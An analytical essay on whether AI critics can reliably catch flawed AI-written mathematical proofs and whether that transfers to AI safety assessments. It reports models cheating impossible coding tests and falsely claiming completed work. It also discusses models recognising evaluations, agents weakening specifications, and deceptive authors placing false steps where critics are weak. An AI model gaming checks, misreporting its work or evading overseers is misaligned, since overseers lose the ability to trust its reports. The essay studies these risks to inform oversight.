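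The number of flawed proofs that get past a critic also depends on how hard the problems are. Liu reports that Google DeepMind's Aletheia solved four open problems in a study of 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős. If a system wrote one proof for each of 700 such problems and got four right, a critic that catches 90% of flawed proofs would pass about 70 of them along with the four sound ones.

Readers can't do this calculation unless they know how many problems the system tried. When OpenAI published ten results in August 2026, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent the same money on without success. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* similarly says that the best results are impressive but don't show how common such successes are. Epoch has therefore assembled a fixed set of unsolved problems, so that readers know how many there were to solve.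 It picks problems whose solutions a program can check, partly because it doesn't think AI judgements of advanced written proofs are accurate enough to rely on (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath*). A checking program doesn't share the author's blind spots, but this restricts the set to problems for which someone can write such a program.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

For its release of 6 October 2026, OpenAI said it had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026). The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Liu notes that the manuscripts credit "OpenAI" and no human authors.

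With numbers like these, a small miss rate matters. Suppose the model had written one proof for each of the 4,000 problems and 300 were sound. To keep the flawed share of the published proofs to 5%, OpenAI's checks could let through only about 16 of the 3,700 flawed ones, a catch rate of 99.6%. The real requirement may be easier to meet, since the model may have given up on many problems without claiming a proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

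A Lean proof gives much better protection against shared blind spots, but OpenAI did not have one for every result. Its August release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, included a Lean certificate for each result. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told Retraction Watch in October that about half of the results had gone out without full verification. Infobae reported in late November, citing the repository, that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

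The results without a Lean proof probably contain a disproportionate share of the errors. Some lack one because Lean's library doesn't yet have the definitions they need, which is little evidence of whether they are right. Others may lack one because the model tried to formalise the argument and got stuck at a false step. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

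The corrections began the next day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, which also relies on Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, so the 14 include both serious and minor faults. Infobae's November report still gives three withdrawals. Citing The Conversation, it adds that OpenAI corrected other manuscripts for faults that had invalidated their conclusions, but it isn't clear whether these are among the 14.

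The accounts also differ on who found the wrong sign. According to Fakti.bg, OpenAI says it discovered the problems in an internal audit. Infobae's November report, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. If OpenAI is right, its own checks could find the error but it ran them too late; if outside experts found it, OpenAI's checks had missed another error.

Withdrawals and revisions together affect 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. The share with mistakes is at least that high, and may be much higher judging by the 11 preprints that OSVerify reviewed. Liu cites the October release as their source, and OSVerify found a mistake in every one. If the 11 had been a random sample, at least three quarters of the manuscripts would probably contain a comparable mistake, since a share of 76% would produce 11 out of 11 only about 5% of the time. But the sample wasn't random, because the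 reviewers picked claims about central problems, which may have the longest and most difficult proofs. Most of the mistakes would also count as repairable, since the main conclusions still held.

People have checked only a small part of the release closely. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, Infobae reported in October. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

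### The two rounds of First Proof

First Proof, the test in which mathematicians set lemmas from their own research, gives a better idea of how often AI-written proofs are right, because its organisers fixed the list of problems in advance. In the first round, OpenAI attempted all ten lemmas, and experts accepted about half of its solutions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that solutions to such problems are hard to verify without expert review.

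Nie and colleagues' research-level test set, which draws on both rounds, gives a rough range for the share of AI-written solutions that are sound. Of its 94 solutions, 35 are sound, and people wrote 17 of the 94. If all 17 are sound, then 18 of the 77 AI-written solutions are sound, or 23%. If none of the 17 are, the share is 45%. The 10% base rate in the example above is therefore somewhat pessimistic for problems of this kind, although these solutions may not be typical of everything the systems wrote.

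The graders also make mistakes. Referees disagreed about some solutions in the second round, which shows that those labels are doubtful. But if every referee misses the same flaw, the proof is recorded as sound and nobody has a reason to check it again. When Nie and colleagues re-examined another set, they found flaws in about one in eight of the solutions that experts had approved. At that rate, about four of First Proof's 35 "sound" solutions would be flawed.

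### Training the author to satisfy the critic

A developer can use the critic's verdicts to train the author as well as to discard rejected proofs. This training rewards the author for every proof the critic passes, including flawed ones.

In the example of 100 candidates, the author writes 10 sound proofs, 81 with errors that the critic detects, and 9 with errors that it misses. The sound proofs and the 9 with missed errors get the same reward, so training makes both kinds more common. Which kind grows faster depends on which is easier to produce. On a hard problem, a proof whose gap the critic misses may well be easier to write than a sound one. Suppose that after training the author writes 15 sound proofs, 27 with errors that the critic misses, and 58 with errors that it detects.

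| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proofs | 10 | 15 |
| Flawed proofs that the critic passes | 9 | 27 |
| Flawed proofs that the critic rejects | 81 | 58 |
| Share of all proofs that pass | 19% | 42% |
| Share of passed proofs that are flawed | 47% | 64% |
| Critic's catch rate | 90% | 68% |

The pass rate has more than doubled. The author has improved and now writes 50% more sound proofs, but readers have less reason than before to trust an approved proof. Although the critic hasn't changed, its catch rate fell because the author now makes different mistakes, so testers have to measure that rate again after each round of training.

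These numbers are invented, and none of the three OSVerify cases shows a model that learned to get flawed proofs past a critic in this way. The risk is plausible because critics respond to surface features. Mahdavi and colleagues suspected that their trained critic had mostly learned to spot badly presented arguments. A model trained to write proofs against that critic could earn much of the reward by improving its presentation without correcting the mathematics.

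Training the critic as well can help if the labels come from an outside source. The real errors in the training data for OSVerify's validator were ones that an untrained version had confirmed using the reference solution. The validator therefore gets no examples of the kinds of error that the untrained version cannot recognise even with the solution. A human expert or a Lean proof could supply the missing examples.

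### Good writing stops being a clue

Mathematicians have long used the quality of the writing to decide which proofs deserve their time. Someone who is careless with definitions is probably careless with proofs too, and a badly written manuscript from a stranger is seldom worth a week's work. This habit can mislead them when an AI system wrote the proof, which may be well written but wrong, or badly written but correct.

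A polished text may prove less than it claims. At the start of the work on the Manin constant, Ping Nie, who had never studied number theory, asked ChatGPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 to prove the conjecture. The systems claimed success, but the authors then found that they had proved only a weaker statement, that the constant divides another number called the degree. A reader who checked every step might have found no fault, because the error was in what the systems said the argument proved. The K2 Team's benchmark showed that critics are also weak on this kind of error.

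The opposite failure is to reject a sound proof because of how it reads. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of OpenAI's October manuscripts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him, according to Infobae. Melissa Lee of Monash University reported that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. If Sutherland is right that most of the results will hold up, a referee who judged them by readability would reject many correct proofs. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

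A critic's objection can be as fluent as a proof. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results, and the model called it a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. Nobody is reported to have confirmed or refuted this. A tester should count the objection as unresolved, because a general warning gives a judge nothing to check.

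When neither the writing nor the critic shows whether a proof is correct, an expert has to read it. Nie and colleagues summarise a September 2026 essay by the mathematician Henry Cohn, *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, which warned that people who produce AI-written solutions without verifying them can shift a substantial amount of work onto other researchers. Checking a proof can take much more effort than generating it. OpenAI says that its average October result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, while Castillo-Ramirez estimated that certifying every proof in a single paper could take a person weeks. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences to help mathematicians interpret the results, but these would not replace checking the proofs line by line.

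### Honest mistakes and deliberate deception

An honest mistake is a false step that the author treats as true. In deliberate deception, the author has worked out that a step is false, or that it has no proof of the step, but presents it as established so that the reader will accept it. The two can look identical on the page, so telling them apart would require evidence of what the system had worked out before it wrote the proof, such as a record of its reasoning.

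The errors in the 11 preprints, the Manin draft, Tang's manuscript, the withdrawn OpenAI papers and the First Proof solutions all look like ordinary mistakes. Nobody has reported evidence that a model knew about them, but deception hasn't been ruled out in every case. OpenAI published summaries of some of its model's reasoning, which could provide clues, but a summary may leave out the relevant passage.

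Tests with planted errors come a little closer to deliberate deception, because someone inserted each error on purpose and sometimes tried to make it subtle. But the person or model who planted it didn't adapt to the critic or defend the proof against objections. Some of the language models in Engels and colleagues' games had to deceive an overseer, though not about mathematics. Perhaps the nearest mathematical example is the Lean file that exploited a kernel bug to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture, but the false proof isn't evidence of an intent to mislead.

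A critic's record on honest mistakes alone could overstate how well it would catch deception. An honest author makes errors where its understanding fails, and the critic will be strong in some of those places. A deceptive author could put its false step where it expects the critic to be weak, for example in a citation to an obscure paper. If it had access to the critic, it could try several versions and submit the one that passed.

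In one respect, though, deception should be easier to expose than an honest mistake. A critic that is a copy of the author can't point out an error that neither recognises. If the author knows that a step is false, the copy probably knows it too, but it may not report it.

Debate, as Irving and colleagues proposed it, tries to give the critic a reason to point out errors by rewarding the critic when the judge sides with it. Suppose an author claims to have a proof of about a million elementary steps, far too many for a person to read. The judge asks the author to state what the proof has established by its halfway point. If the proof contains a false step, the critic says which half it is in. The author then states what has been established by the midpoint of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds, one step is left (2²⁰ is about a million), and the judge can check it.

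This works if the critic knows where the false step is. If it knows only that the conclusion is wrong, it has to guess at each round and has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a single false step. A deceptive author would therefore do best with a proof whose flaw even a copy of the author would find hard to locate. The game also fails if the critic prefers to help the author, or if the judge gets the last step wrong. The debate experiments described earlier mostly used reading questions, code and puzzles, so they are weak evidence about proofs.

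Random review doesn't depend on a critic's cooperation. A journal or developer could choose 10% of accepted proofs at random and have experts examine them in full. If the experts catch 90% of the flawed proofs they examine, each flawed proof has a 9% chance of being caught. An author that submits 30 of them has only about a 6% chance (0.91³⁰) of escaping detection. Random review is therefore good at exposing repeated deception but poor at stopping any single false proof, which gets through 91% of the time.

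The experts' 90% detection rate is also an assumption, and it probably holds better for honest mistakes than for hidden ones. If they find only 30% of hidden errors, an author with 30 flawed proofs goes undetected about 40% of the time (0.97³⁰). Zhang and colleagues' random checks avoid part of this problem, because their guarantee holds however the AI answers. If a claim can be checked this way, as a matrix product can, a deceptive author gains nothing from knowing the method, provided it commits to its answer before the judge draws the random numbers.

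## Which features of mathematics does other AI work lack?

A random check can expose a wrong matrix product, even one from a deceptive author, because the claim is exact and one mismatch refutes it. Mathematics also helps critics because people can check a proof one step at a time, mostly agree on what counts as a valid step, and can usually wait for the truth without anyone being harmed. Work in other fields has some of these features, but assessments of whether an AI system is safe have very few.

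### A lemma and a safety claim

One of the mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues' critic found was the claim that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is always positive semidefinite. A matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has this property if ax² + (b + c)xy + dy² is never negative, whatever numbers x and y stand for. Two small matrices refute the claim:

- Rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) give x², which is never negative.
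- Rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) give x² − 2xy + y², or (x − y)², which is never negative either.
- Their product has rows (1, −1) and (0, 0) and gives x² − xy, which is −1 when x = 1 and y = 2.

Anyone who can multiply matrices can confirm this in a minute, and it doesn't matter how many other pairs of matrices obey the rule. A critic could also propose restricting the claim to symmetric matrices whose product is the same in either order, since it holds for those.

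A developer might want to claim, in a safety assessment of a new model, that the model does not deceive its evaluators.

| What helps a critic | The lemma | The safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| An exact claim | The definition fixes what would make it false | People first have to agree on what counts as deceiving |
| A single flaw that refutes | One pair of matrices | One false answer may be an honest mistake |
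| Steps to check one at a time | Each line follows from earlier lines | Each test result needs a judgement about what it shows |
| An agreed standard | Everyone accepts the same multiplication | Experts differ on how much evidence is enough |
| A truth that arrives without harm | The authors publish a correction | The clearest proof of deception may be an accident after release |

Few people would call a model deceptive for repeating a falsehood from its training data, but a model that answers every question truthfully may well be deceptive if it leaves out the one fact that matters. Published safety claims are often even less exact than claims about deception. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models and reviews developers' safety reports, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "do not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly" to later catastrophes.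 The conclusion doesn't give a number for either "significant" or "significantly".

### What an objection can settle

A critic might produce a transcript in which the model falsely tells an evaluator that it ran a test. If the developer had claimed that the model never deceives anyone, the transcript might refute the claim. But the developer could reply that the model was confused, or that such false reports occur once in ten thousand conversations and the assessment already allows for them.

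In an external review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) thought that the model might have recognised when Anthropic was testing it, which would weaken the results. The reviewers also noted that the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour and that several supporting claims were weak without further analysis. They still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible".

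In mathematics, a proof with a substantial error gives no guarantee until someone repairs it. A safety assessment combines many pieces of evidence, and an objection to one of them usually makes the conclusion less certain without overturning it, so it is hard to tell whether a critic was right about the conclusion. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A tester couldn't treat this change as proof that the earlier rating was a mistake, because the new rating also reflects newer models and evidence.

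Checking steps one at a time also works less well outside mathematics. If every step of a proof is valid, the conclusion follows. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on checking the plans of AI agents, describes an experiment with agents that used software tools to carry out transactions. Blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safely completed task.

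A mathematical argument is normally all on the page, but an outside critic of other AI work sometimes can't see the steps. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's own test suites and monitoring. METR's reviewers received extra material and answers to more than two dozen questions, which most critics would not get.

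Computer code shares more of these features with mathematics. A failing test can show that a program doesn't meet its specification, and programmers can usually run the test without harming anyone. But somebody has to write the specification, and a bad one leads to wrong labels, as in the task about a series of dates that Elasky and colleagues described.

### A truth that arrives too late

In much ordinary work, people can wait for results to reveal a mistake. A commenter on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out that a company that hires a bad head of marketing will eventually notice the lack of customers. The commenter grouped alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with bridge design, where the failure that reveals a mistake may be a disaster.

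Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". He suggests that alignment research may be harder to automate than research that makes AI systems more capable, because it has a shortage of tasks whose outcomes people can safely observe.

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report relied partly on outcomes. The reviewers said they would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is some evidence, but it is weak. A model with a 1% chance of causing a major incident each week would still go four weeks without one 96% of the time. With a 0.1% weekly chance, the figure would be 99.6%, so four weeks without an incident barely help distinguish the two cases. This evidence also comes after the decision to release the model, which the assessment was supposed to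 inform.

### The AI Security Institute's argument

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute explain what these differences could mean if AI agents take over alignment research. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps people study the next and produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps assess its successor. People do a smaller share of the work each time.

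The plan could fail because the agents sabotage the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next agent. Bowkis and colleagues set both cases aside and argue that research by agents that are not scheming could still look convincing and be badly wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that nobody can safely test a very capable AI system by putting it in a position to do serious harm, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Somebody then has to judge what the results show about the real system. Bowkis and colleagues call this a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise, because human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. Agents trained on that judgement would learn its mistakes, and people reviewing the agents' work would overlook the same mistakes.

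They cite the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light, as evidence that whole fields can judge badly. Physicists widely accepted it until the work of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein in 1905. The example shows that experts can share a mistake for a long time, but experiments eventually helped correct this one. The argument that AI safety researchers would stay wrong depends on their lacking that kind of feedback, so it is much weaker wherever they can test a claim safely.

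### Would reviewers miss more errors?

Human research also contains errors. Bowkis and colleagues therefore need to show that errors in AI-written research would be harder to find. They give several reasons:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might call a file "scheming_test.py", which would tell the model under test what the test was for.
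- Agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully.
- Agents with the same training may repeat one another's mistakes.

The paper cites developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default when given impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models sometimes present failed work as finished, but not that reviewers are fooled, since the testers knew that the tasks were impossible. Bowkis and colleagues also acknowledge that many such errors are currently easy to catch.

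Mathematics supplies more direct evidence because errors that reviewers missed can still be found later. AI checks overlooked the errors in the Manin draft and the 11 OpenAI preprints, but OSVerify found them while running on OpenAI models, so a shared origin doesn't make errors undetectable. No one has measured whether AI research is more correlated than human research. People also share teachers, methods and fashionable assumptions, and Bowkis and colleagues count shared human biases among the sources of correlation.

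One reader of the paper doubted that the errors would lead to false confidence. The reader argued that people already know AI systems produce plausible but bad work and will give it less weight, so a million AI-written papers may persuade them only as much as a few thousand human ones. The main harm would then be wasted effort. That is plausible for people who know roughly how bad the work is. But the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers as they researched them, so people may not discount AI work as much as they should.

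### Combining correct results

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every study in it is correct. Suppose that an honest model always passes a certain kind of test, a scheming model passes it half the time, and people initially think the model is equally likely to be honest or scheming. If the model passes ten independent tests, the probability that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%, because a scheming model has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten.

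Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the model can recognise these tests, in which case a scheming model would pass them all. The overall probability that a scheming model passes all ten is then 0.1 + 0.9/1,024, or about 10%. If the model passes all ten, the probability that it is scheming is about 9%, roughly ninety times as high as before. Running a hundred tests instead of ten would still leave it at about 9%, because all the results, though accurate, depend on the same doubtful assumption that the model cannot recognise the tests.

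Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an example of ten research papers that rely on one theory of how AI agents behave. The dependence may be hard to see, because two groups of papers can be connected even if no two individual papers are. A new ability in the next agent could also undermine many papers at once. Picking out a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but people would then have to trust whoever picked them.

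Mathematicians combine lemmas by deduction, so they don't face this problem in the same form. If a theorem depends on ten lemmas and each has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that at least one is flawed is at most 10%, whether or not the errors are correlated. A calculation that multiplies the strength of separate pieces of evidence has no such limit.

A reader of the paper compared the problem to the models that banks used before 2008 to price packages of loans. The banks had estimated how defaults were connected using data from a period when house prices only rose. The mathematics was sound, but the results were badly wrong when prices fell. The reader argued that better arithmetic would not have helped, because nobody at the banks had a reason to question the assumption that defaults would follow the same pattern.

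The same difficulty limits methods such as debate, which break a hard question into smaller ones. The judge of a debate about a proof ends up checking a single elementary step, whereas the judge of a debate about a safety assessment may have to decide how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model is to a much larger one. Bowkis and colleagues think the division is still useful if each smaller question is easier than the original, but they say it is an open question whether this holds for alignment research. Existing methods also don't specify how to combine the answers when their errors are correlated.

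### Arguments that people cannot follow

Bowkis and colleagues' most speculative claim is that aligning a very capable AI system may require arguments that people can't understand, because they use unfamiliar concepts or patterns from huge amounts of data. Mathematics already has a version of this in the 17 million lines of Lean that Alpöge published on the Riemann hypothesis, but Lean's kernel can check those. No comparable checker exists for the argument that a model will behave well in situations nobody has tested.

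People can sometimes test an argument they don't understand by checking its predictions. This would work for an argument about how a model behaves in the laboratory, but not for one whose predictions only a dangerous deployment could test.

A commenter who works on verifying self-driving cars and similar machines thought that Bowkis and colleagues had made the unsupervisable part too large. Engineers in that field list the situations that matter, measure how many of them their tests have covered, and look for ones missing from the list. Many failures they find this way become ordinary checks. The commenter thought the hardest remaining problem was a system that behaves differently because someone is measuring it. METR had the same worry about Opus 4.6. The commenter also conceded that this method doesn't address how to combine connected evidence, and that a list of situations is never certain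 to be complete.

### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

The commenter on marketing and bridges was responding to Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, which sorts research by how people evaluate it. He distinguishes three kinds:

- "Number go up" research aims to improve a precise measure, such as how accurately a model predicts text.
- "Normal science" includes physics, biology and mathematics. Researchers ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data or whether a calculation is right.
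- "Conceptual research" includes philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debate. No experiment or formal method is available when people have to evaluate it, so they can only think and argue.

Carlsmith classifies results by how people can check them, regardless of how much original thought they took. He counts Einstein's theory of relativity as normal science because physicists could check its predictions and its mathematics. He thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science and a weak one with conceptual research, where disagreements persist.

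Much alignment research consists of experiments on AI models, which Carlsmith counts as normal science, so he is fairly optimistic that AI systems could safely take over this part. The systems could then run many experiments to find better ways of evaluating conceptual research. Two possible experiments would copy what testers already do with proofs. Developers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields could reach them with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them.

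A safety assessment doesn't fit neatly into one of the three kinds. Carlsmith says even a good one is partly a conceptual project, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. In the claim about deceiving evaluators, the honesty tests are normal science, but the conclusion about untested situations is not.

Carlsmith also explains why it matters who produced the work. A police investigator may believe an alibi because it is detailed and consistent and the suspect seems unable to invent it. The same alibi would prove little if the suspect were far cleverer than the investigator. A proof that passes a complete check is sound whoever wrote it. A safety assessment is more like the alibi, because its honesty tests are weaker evidence if the model can fake the results.

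### Objections to the classification

One commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that normal science already depends on conceptual work. When he looked up how long certain signalling chemicals take to be reabsorbed after nerve cells release them, he found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both figures. He thought that one group had made a wrong assumption about what its experiment measured, and that researchers who relied only on data would never have noticed.

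Carlsmith replied that he defines conceptual research by the tools for evaluating it, and that if an AI system proposed the explanation, biologists could design an experiment to test it. The commenter answered that experiments can test only the ideas the system proposes. If it reports that a paper is missing nothing, nobody can verify that. Carlsmith thought this difficulty was no worse than in other fields, provided the AI isn't deliberately withholding ideas.

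The commenter's point also applies to proofs, but testers can audit a random sample of the unflagged proofs. Such an audit would be much less reliable for conceptual research, where experts disagree. So Carlsmith's reply seems right for biology but weaker for safety assessments.

Another commenter thought the three kinds were a distraction and only the difference between easy and hard to verify mattered. Carlsmith agreed that this is what ultimately matters, but he wanted to explain what makes research easy to verify. He considers experiments and formal methods among the most important factors. His grouping puts mathematics and biology together as normal science, which hides a difference that matters for testing critics. When an attempt to repeat a biological experiment fails, the failure doesn't show which of the two experiments was faulty.

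A third objection is that success on easy tasks may not carry over to hard ones. Carlsmith proposes training an AI system on the easiest problems and checking it on somewhat harder ones to predict how it will do where people can't check it. A commenter replied that a system might learn to produce work that looks good to people. On problems that people can evaluate, this would be almost indistinguishable from learning to produce good work. The difference would appear only on the hardest problems, where nobody could see it. Carlsmith had acknowledged this danger for systems that scheme, but the commenter's version doesn't require scheming.

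### Fuzzy mathematics and exact safety claims

Not every question about mathematics is exact, either. Deciding whether a formal statement matches a published theorem requires knowing what the theorem's authors meant. Judging whether a result matters is even less exact. The researchers in Bianchi and colleagues' study could agree that a formula was wrong and disagree about whether the mistake was substantive. A proof assistant could not have settled whether the October manuscripts that OpenAI considered significant really were.

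People can, however, state some safety claims exactly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists several properties that engineers could prove about the systems around an AI model, such as that an agent can operate only within approved systems, or that access controls strictly determine which files a program can read or change. Proving that a model under evaluation cannot open the file containing the answers, or that it cannot edit the log of its own actions, would rule out some ways of deceiving the evaluators. The model could still give them a false explanation of what it did.

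*FormalJudge* (2026) applies formal checking to the behaviour of AI agents. A language model extracts individual facts from the record of an agent's actions, and a solver, a program that works out what follows logically from a set of statements, decides whether those facts satisfy the rules. The stated advantage is that an agent cannot persuade a solver to give a wrong verdict, but it might still mislead the language model that supplies the facts. For example, if an agent needs a customer's consent before it makes a payment, the solver can check that consent came first, but the language model has to decide whether a reply such as "sounds fine, I suppose" counts as consent.

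Translating rules into formal language is another weak point. The survey of 38 studies found that language models usually get the syntax right but often get the meaning wrong. It warns that checks based on such rules could give false assurance.

### Software checks the answer, people check the question

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, proposes that proof assistants check the answer while people check the question. His example is Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof runs to hundreds of pages and few people can follow it, but the statement takes one line. If someone has proved the theorem in Lean, a reader needs to check only that the Lean statement means the same thing.

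*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) argues that having an AI system write the formal proofs only moves the problem, because people would then have to check proofs too long to read or trust the system that wrote them. This seems mistaken for proofs in Lean, because the kernel checks every line regardless of who wrote it. As *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out, an AI system's errors can then only waste time, as long as the checker works. The objection does apply to the statement being proved and the definitions behind it, which people still have to read.

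Miranda accepts this limit and thinks a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof. The risk grows when the same AI system writes both the statement and the proof. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) warns that an agent might quietly weaken a specification to make a difficult proof succeed. An extreme case is a rule that applies only when a request is both approved and not approved. Every program obeys that rule because no such request exists. The suggested protections include preventing the agent from editing the specification and automatically checking that its conditions can occur.

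Miranda also mentions Gödel's result that some true statements have no proof within a given formal system. An unprovable claim matters less in practice than a wrong one, because it leaves people without an answer rather than with a false one.

He goes further and suggests that people could in principle express most of what they care about mathematically, even love. That may be so, but writing a formal definition is easier than agreeing that it is the right one. Someone could define deception precisely, and experts would still argue about whether the definition should cover misleading omissions. The kernel would accept valid proofs about the definition whether or not it was a good one.

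Scale is another obstacle to proof. Even with an agreed definition of deception, the claim that a model does not deceive its evaluators covers every message they might send. If each message has only 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages, far too many to test one by one. A proof would have to establish a general property of the model's billions of parameters.

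Researchers could instead prove a weaker theorem, for example that the model does not deceive its evaluators if it behaves the same way in tests and in use. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that any such proof depends on its assumptions and on how well the formal description matches the deployed system, and regards this as a strength because people can inspect the assumptions. But no kernel can check whether the model does behave the same way in tests and in use, and to find out, researchers would have to test a model that might recognise the test.

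## Does a critic's record in mathematics predict its record elsewhere?

Because proofs are unusually easy to check, a critic could do well on them and badly on most other work. Several studies have scored the same critics, or critics built the same way, on mathematics and on other subjects. None fixed a critic's settings on proofs and then tested it in fields where the correct answer is known only later, but their results give some idea of what such a test might find.

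### The same critics on mathematics, medicine and law

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets of sound and flawed reasoning. Four cover medical exam questions, graduate-level science, technical problems and Python programs. The fifth contains AI-written arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Critics had to judge whether each solution, or each sentence in the fifth dataset, was sound, and to identify any flaws.

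The dataset closest to mathematics has 95 problems, some of them from physics, engineering and finance. GPT-4 inserted an error into a correct solution to each one, and people reviewed and revised the results.

An extended version, *FindTheFlaws* (2025), gives full scores for five models. Two of them were the strongest overall.

| Dataset | o3-mini: catch rate | o3-mini: false-rejection rate | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: catch rate | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: false-rejection rate |
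|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and related problems | 99% | 23% | 95% | 32% |
| Graduate-level science | 96% | 45% | 92% | 42% |
| Python programs | 98% | 3% | 93% | 19% |
| Medical exam questions | 78% | 0% | 79% | 5% |
| Surgery (by sentence) | 85% | 6% | 83% | 11% |
| Lojban (by sentence) | 90% | 33% | 92% | 30% |
| Law (by sentence) | 48% | 8% | 86% | 8% |

Anyone who had picked a critic by its accuracy on the mathematics set would have chosen the worst of the five models for legal arguments. That model, o3-mini, gave the most accurate verdicts on five of these seven sets, including mathematics, and came second on Lojban, but it came last in law. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came last on mathematics and second in law. The law set is based on only ten questions, so o3-mini's true catch rate there could be anywhere from 29% to 68%, but even 68% is well below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score.

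False-rejection rates varied even more. Given the same instructions, o3-mini accepted every sound medical answer but rejected 45% of the sound science solutions. A low false-rejection rate in one field may therefore not carry over to another.

The datasets also differ in more than subject, so the scores can't show how much of the variation comes from the field itself. The medical errors arose naturally in GPT-4's output, while experts revised many of the flawed science solutions to make them more likely to fool a non-expert. Judging a sentence is also a different task from judging a whole solution.

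A critic can reach the correct verdict without finding the error. On the mathematics set, o3-mini rejected 99% of the flawed solutions but identified the planted error in only 75%, according to the Claude model that compared its explanations with the labels. The hardest task used arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons, much like a faulty proof of a true theorem. The best model found the flaw named by one expert 40% of the time, and a second expert found it 26% of the time. Because the experts agreed so rarely, the labels probably account for part of the difficulty.

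### Where experts did better

In the 2025 version, human experts had a clear lead only on Lojban, with an F1 score of 0.92 compared with 0.77 for the best model. The 2026 version added newer models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, and the best model's score rose to 0.90, within the margin of error of the experts' score. Experts were also ahead in law, surgery and Python, but by less than one point in each.

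In medicine the best model scored 0.94 and a single clinician 0.55. That comparison probably overstates the model's advantage. The questions came from an existing exam collection, so the answers may have been in a model's training data, and the researchers had chosen mostly questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Two clinicians working separately gave the same answer to only 61% of the questions.

The researchers had no human scores for mathematics or science. They gave o3 both the sound and the flawed solution and asked it to describe the first error. This measures how closely a well-informed reader agrees with the labels, but not how well an expert would do. All the tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher.

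### Critics trained only on mathematics

*VersaPRM* (2025) tested critics trained only on mathematics to score reasoning steps. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote 16 solutions to each of about 150 multiple-choice questions in each of 14 subjects. The researchers measured how many more questions they got right by giving more weight to solutions the critic scored highly than by taking the most common answer.

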